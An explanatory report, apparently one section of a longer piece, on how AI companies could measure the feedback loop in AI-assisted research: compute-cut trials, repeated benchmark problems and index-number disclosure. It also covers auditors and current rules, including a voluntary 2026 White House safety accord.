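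To learn how much experiment compute limits research, a company could give similar teams different compute budgets. If doubling a team's budget raises its progress by 41 per cent, compute has a weight of about one half, assuming that λ is 1. Small changes reveal much less about the elasticity of substitution (σ), which determines whether abundant AI labour can make up for scarce chips. The table shows a team's research effort as a multiple of its starting level, if labour and compute have equal weights:

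| Team's experiment compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Halved | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Cut to one eighth | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Cut to one sixty-fourth | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Large cuts to researchers' compute distinguish the three cases far better than doubling it does. They also imitate the situation that matters for the loop, in which a company has much more AI labour per chip than it has today. Such a trial frees compute but wastes some of the researchers' time.

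Teams whose compute budgets have just been cut may do badly because they are in the middle of projects that need large experiments. Given a year, they might find ideas they could test with little compute, so a short trial would exaggerate the importance of compute. A trial would understate its importance if these teams borrowed results from teams with full budgets.

Cunningham and colleagues would ideally randomise both labour and compute, but they acknowledge that this would be expensive. Using AI labour in place of people would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If λ is 1, doubling both doubles progress, so the last answer gives an estimate of λ, and the other two give the weights. The answers can't determine σ, because no manager can reliably tell a gain of 33 per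 cent from one of 41 per cent.

### Repeating one research problem

A company could also keep a research problem unchanged and give it to each new model. If the company keeps the training code from several dates as well, it can separate improvement in the models from the growing difficulty of research. The invented figures below show the cost of the AI labour that improves the code's efficiency by a further 10 per cent in a fixed time:

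| Model | 2024 code | 2026 code, four times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Newer model, 10 ECI points better | $400 | $800 |

For either model, a fourfold rise in the code's efficiency doubles the cost of the next improvement. Efficiency therefore doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so r is 2. For either version of the code, the newer model does the same work at 40 per cent of the older model's cost, so each ECI point makes AI labour about 10 per cent more effective. Multiplying that percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives the percentage rise in total research effort per ECI point.

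Burtsev argues that the most informative sign is whether each gain in research ability is more effective than the last at producing another. Repeating the test for every release would show whether this is happening, at least for the chosen problem.

A serious weakness of the test is that models may have learned from public sources how people improved the 2024 code. The old problem would then look too easy compared with the later one, and the estimate of r would be too low. Using unpublished code would reduce this error. The company would also need to test several kinds of problem with several budgets, because AI agents can make easy gains early on and then stall, as METR's agents did when speeding up NanoGPT.

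### Publishing results without revealing methods

The return to research, r, depends on growth rates, so a company can publish index numbers and keep the underlying amounts secret. If indices of algorithmic efficiency and research effort both start at 100, and a year later efficiency reaches 450 and effort reaches 300, r is about 1.4. Rivals would learn how fast the company's algorithms are improving, which may itself be sensitive, but not how many chips it has or which algorithms it uses.

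Publishing ranges would hide more, but the uncertainty grows when readers combine them. If efficiency grew four- to sixfold and effort 2.5- to 3.5-fold, r could be from 1.1 to 2. The company knows the exact figures, so it could calculate r itself and publish a narrow range for it without disclosing either growth rate.

Companies must define a researcher, an experiment and a final training run in the same way for their figures to be comparable. Chan and colleagues suggest that existing tax definitions of research spending could help. They also recommend that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals protect individual companies but can hide one whose loop is much stronger than the rest. For example, if one of six companies has a loop strength of 1.1 and the others 0.3, the average is only 0.43.

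Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which the government would receive the details and the public a more general report. American officials could seek the details through voluntary partnerships or existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. At Toner and colleagues' workshop, participants with government experience noted that companies already share information informally. A strict legal duty might make companies more guarded, and it might keep requiring indicators after they became obsolete.

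An outside auditor could check the figures and publish a conclusion, as METR did at Anthropic. The auditor could give two ranges to show how much the conclusion depends on withheld evidence. For example, the published evidence might allow a loop strength between 0.2 and 1.1, while the confidential records narrow it to between 0.4 and 0.6. A second auditor, working separately from the same records, could test whether the narrower range depended on one team's judgement.

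### What present rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company can do this without measuring how much those models speed up its research. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of compute for the systems it covers, which could help with one of the five requests. Toner and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI revealed much about how far companies had automated their research. They added that the EU's act may not cover models that companies use internally outside the EU.

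The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers independent audits and protections against unintended system access (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said companies would review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and have their boards review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

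The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

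Some auditors want rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules, but their concern is reasonable. Estimating a return to research also requires different skills from checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

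None of the five dated commitments mentions algorithmic efficiency, research spending or AI's contribution to research. A company could meet all of them by the end of January without measuring any factor in its loop. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies could add these quantities to their auditors' work without waiting for a new law.
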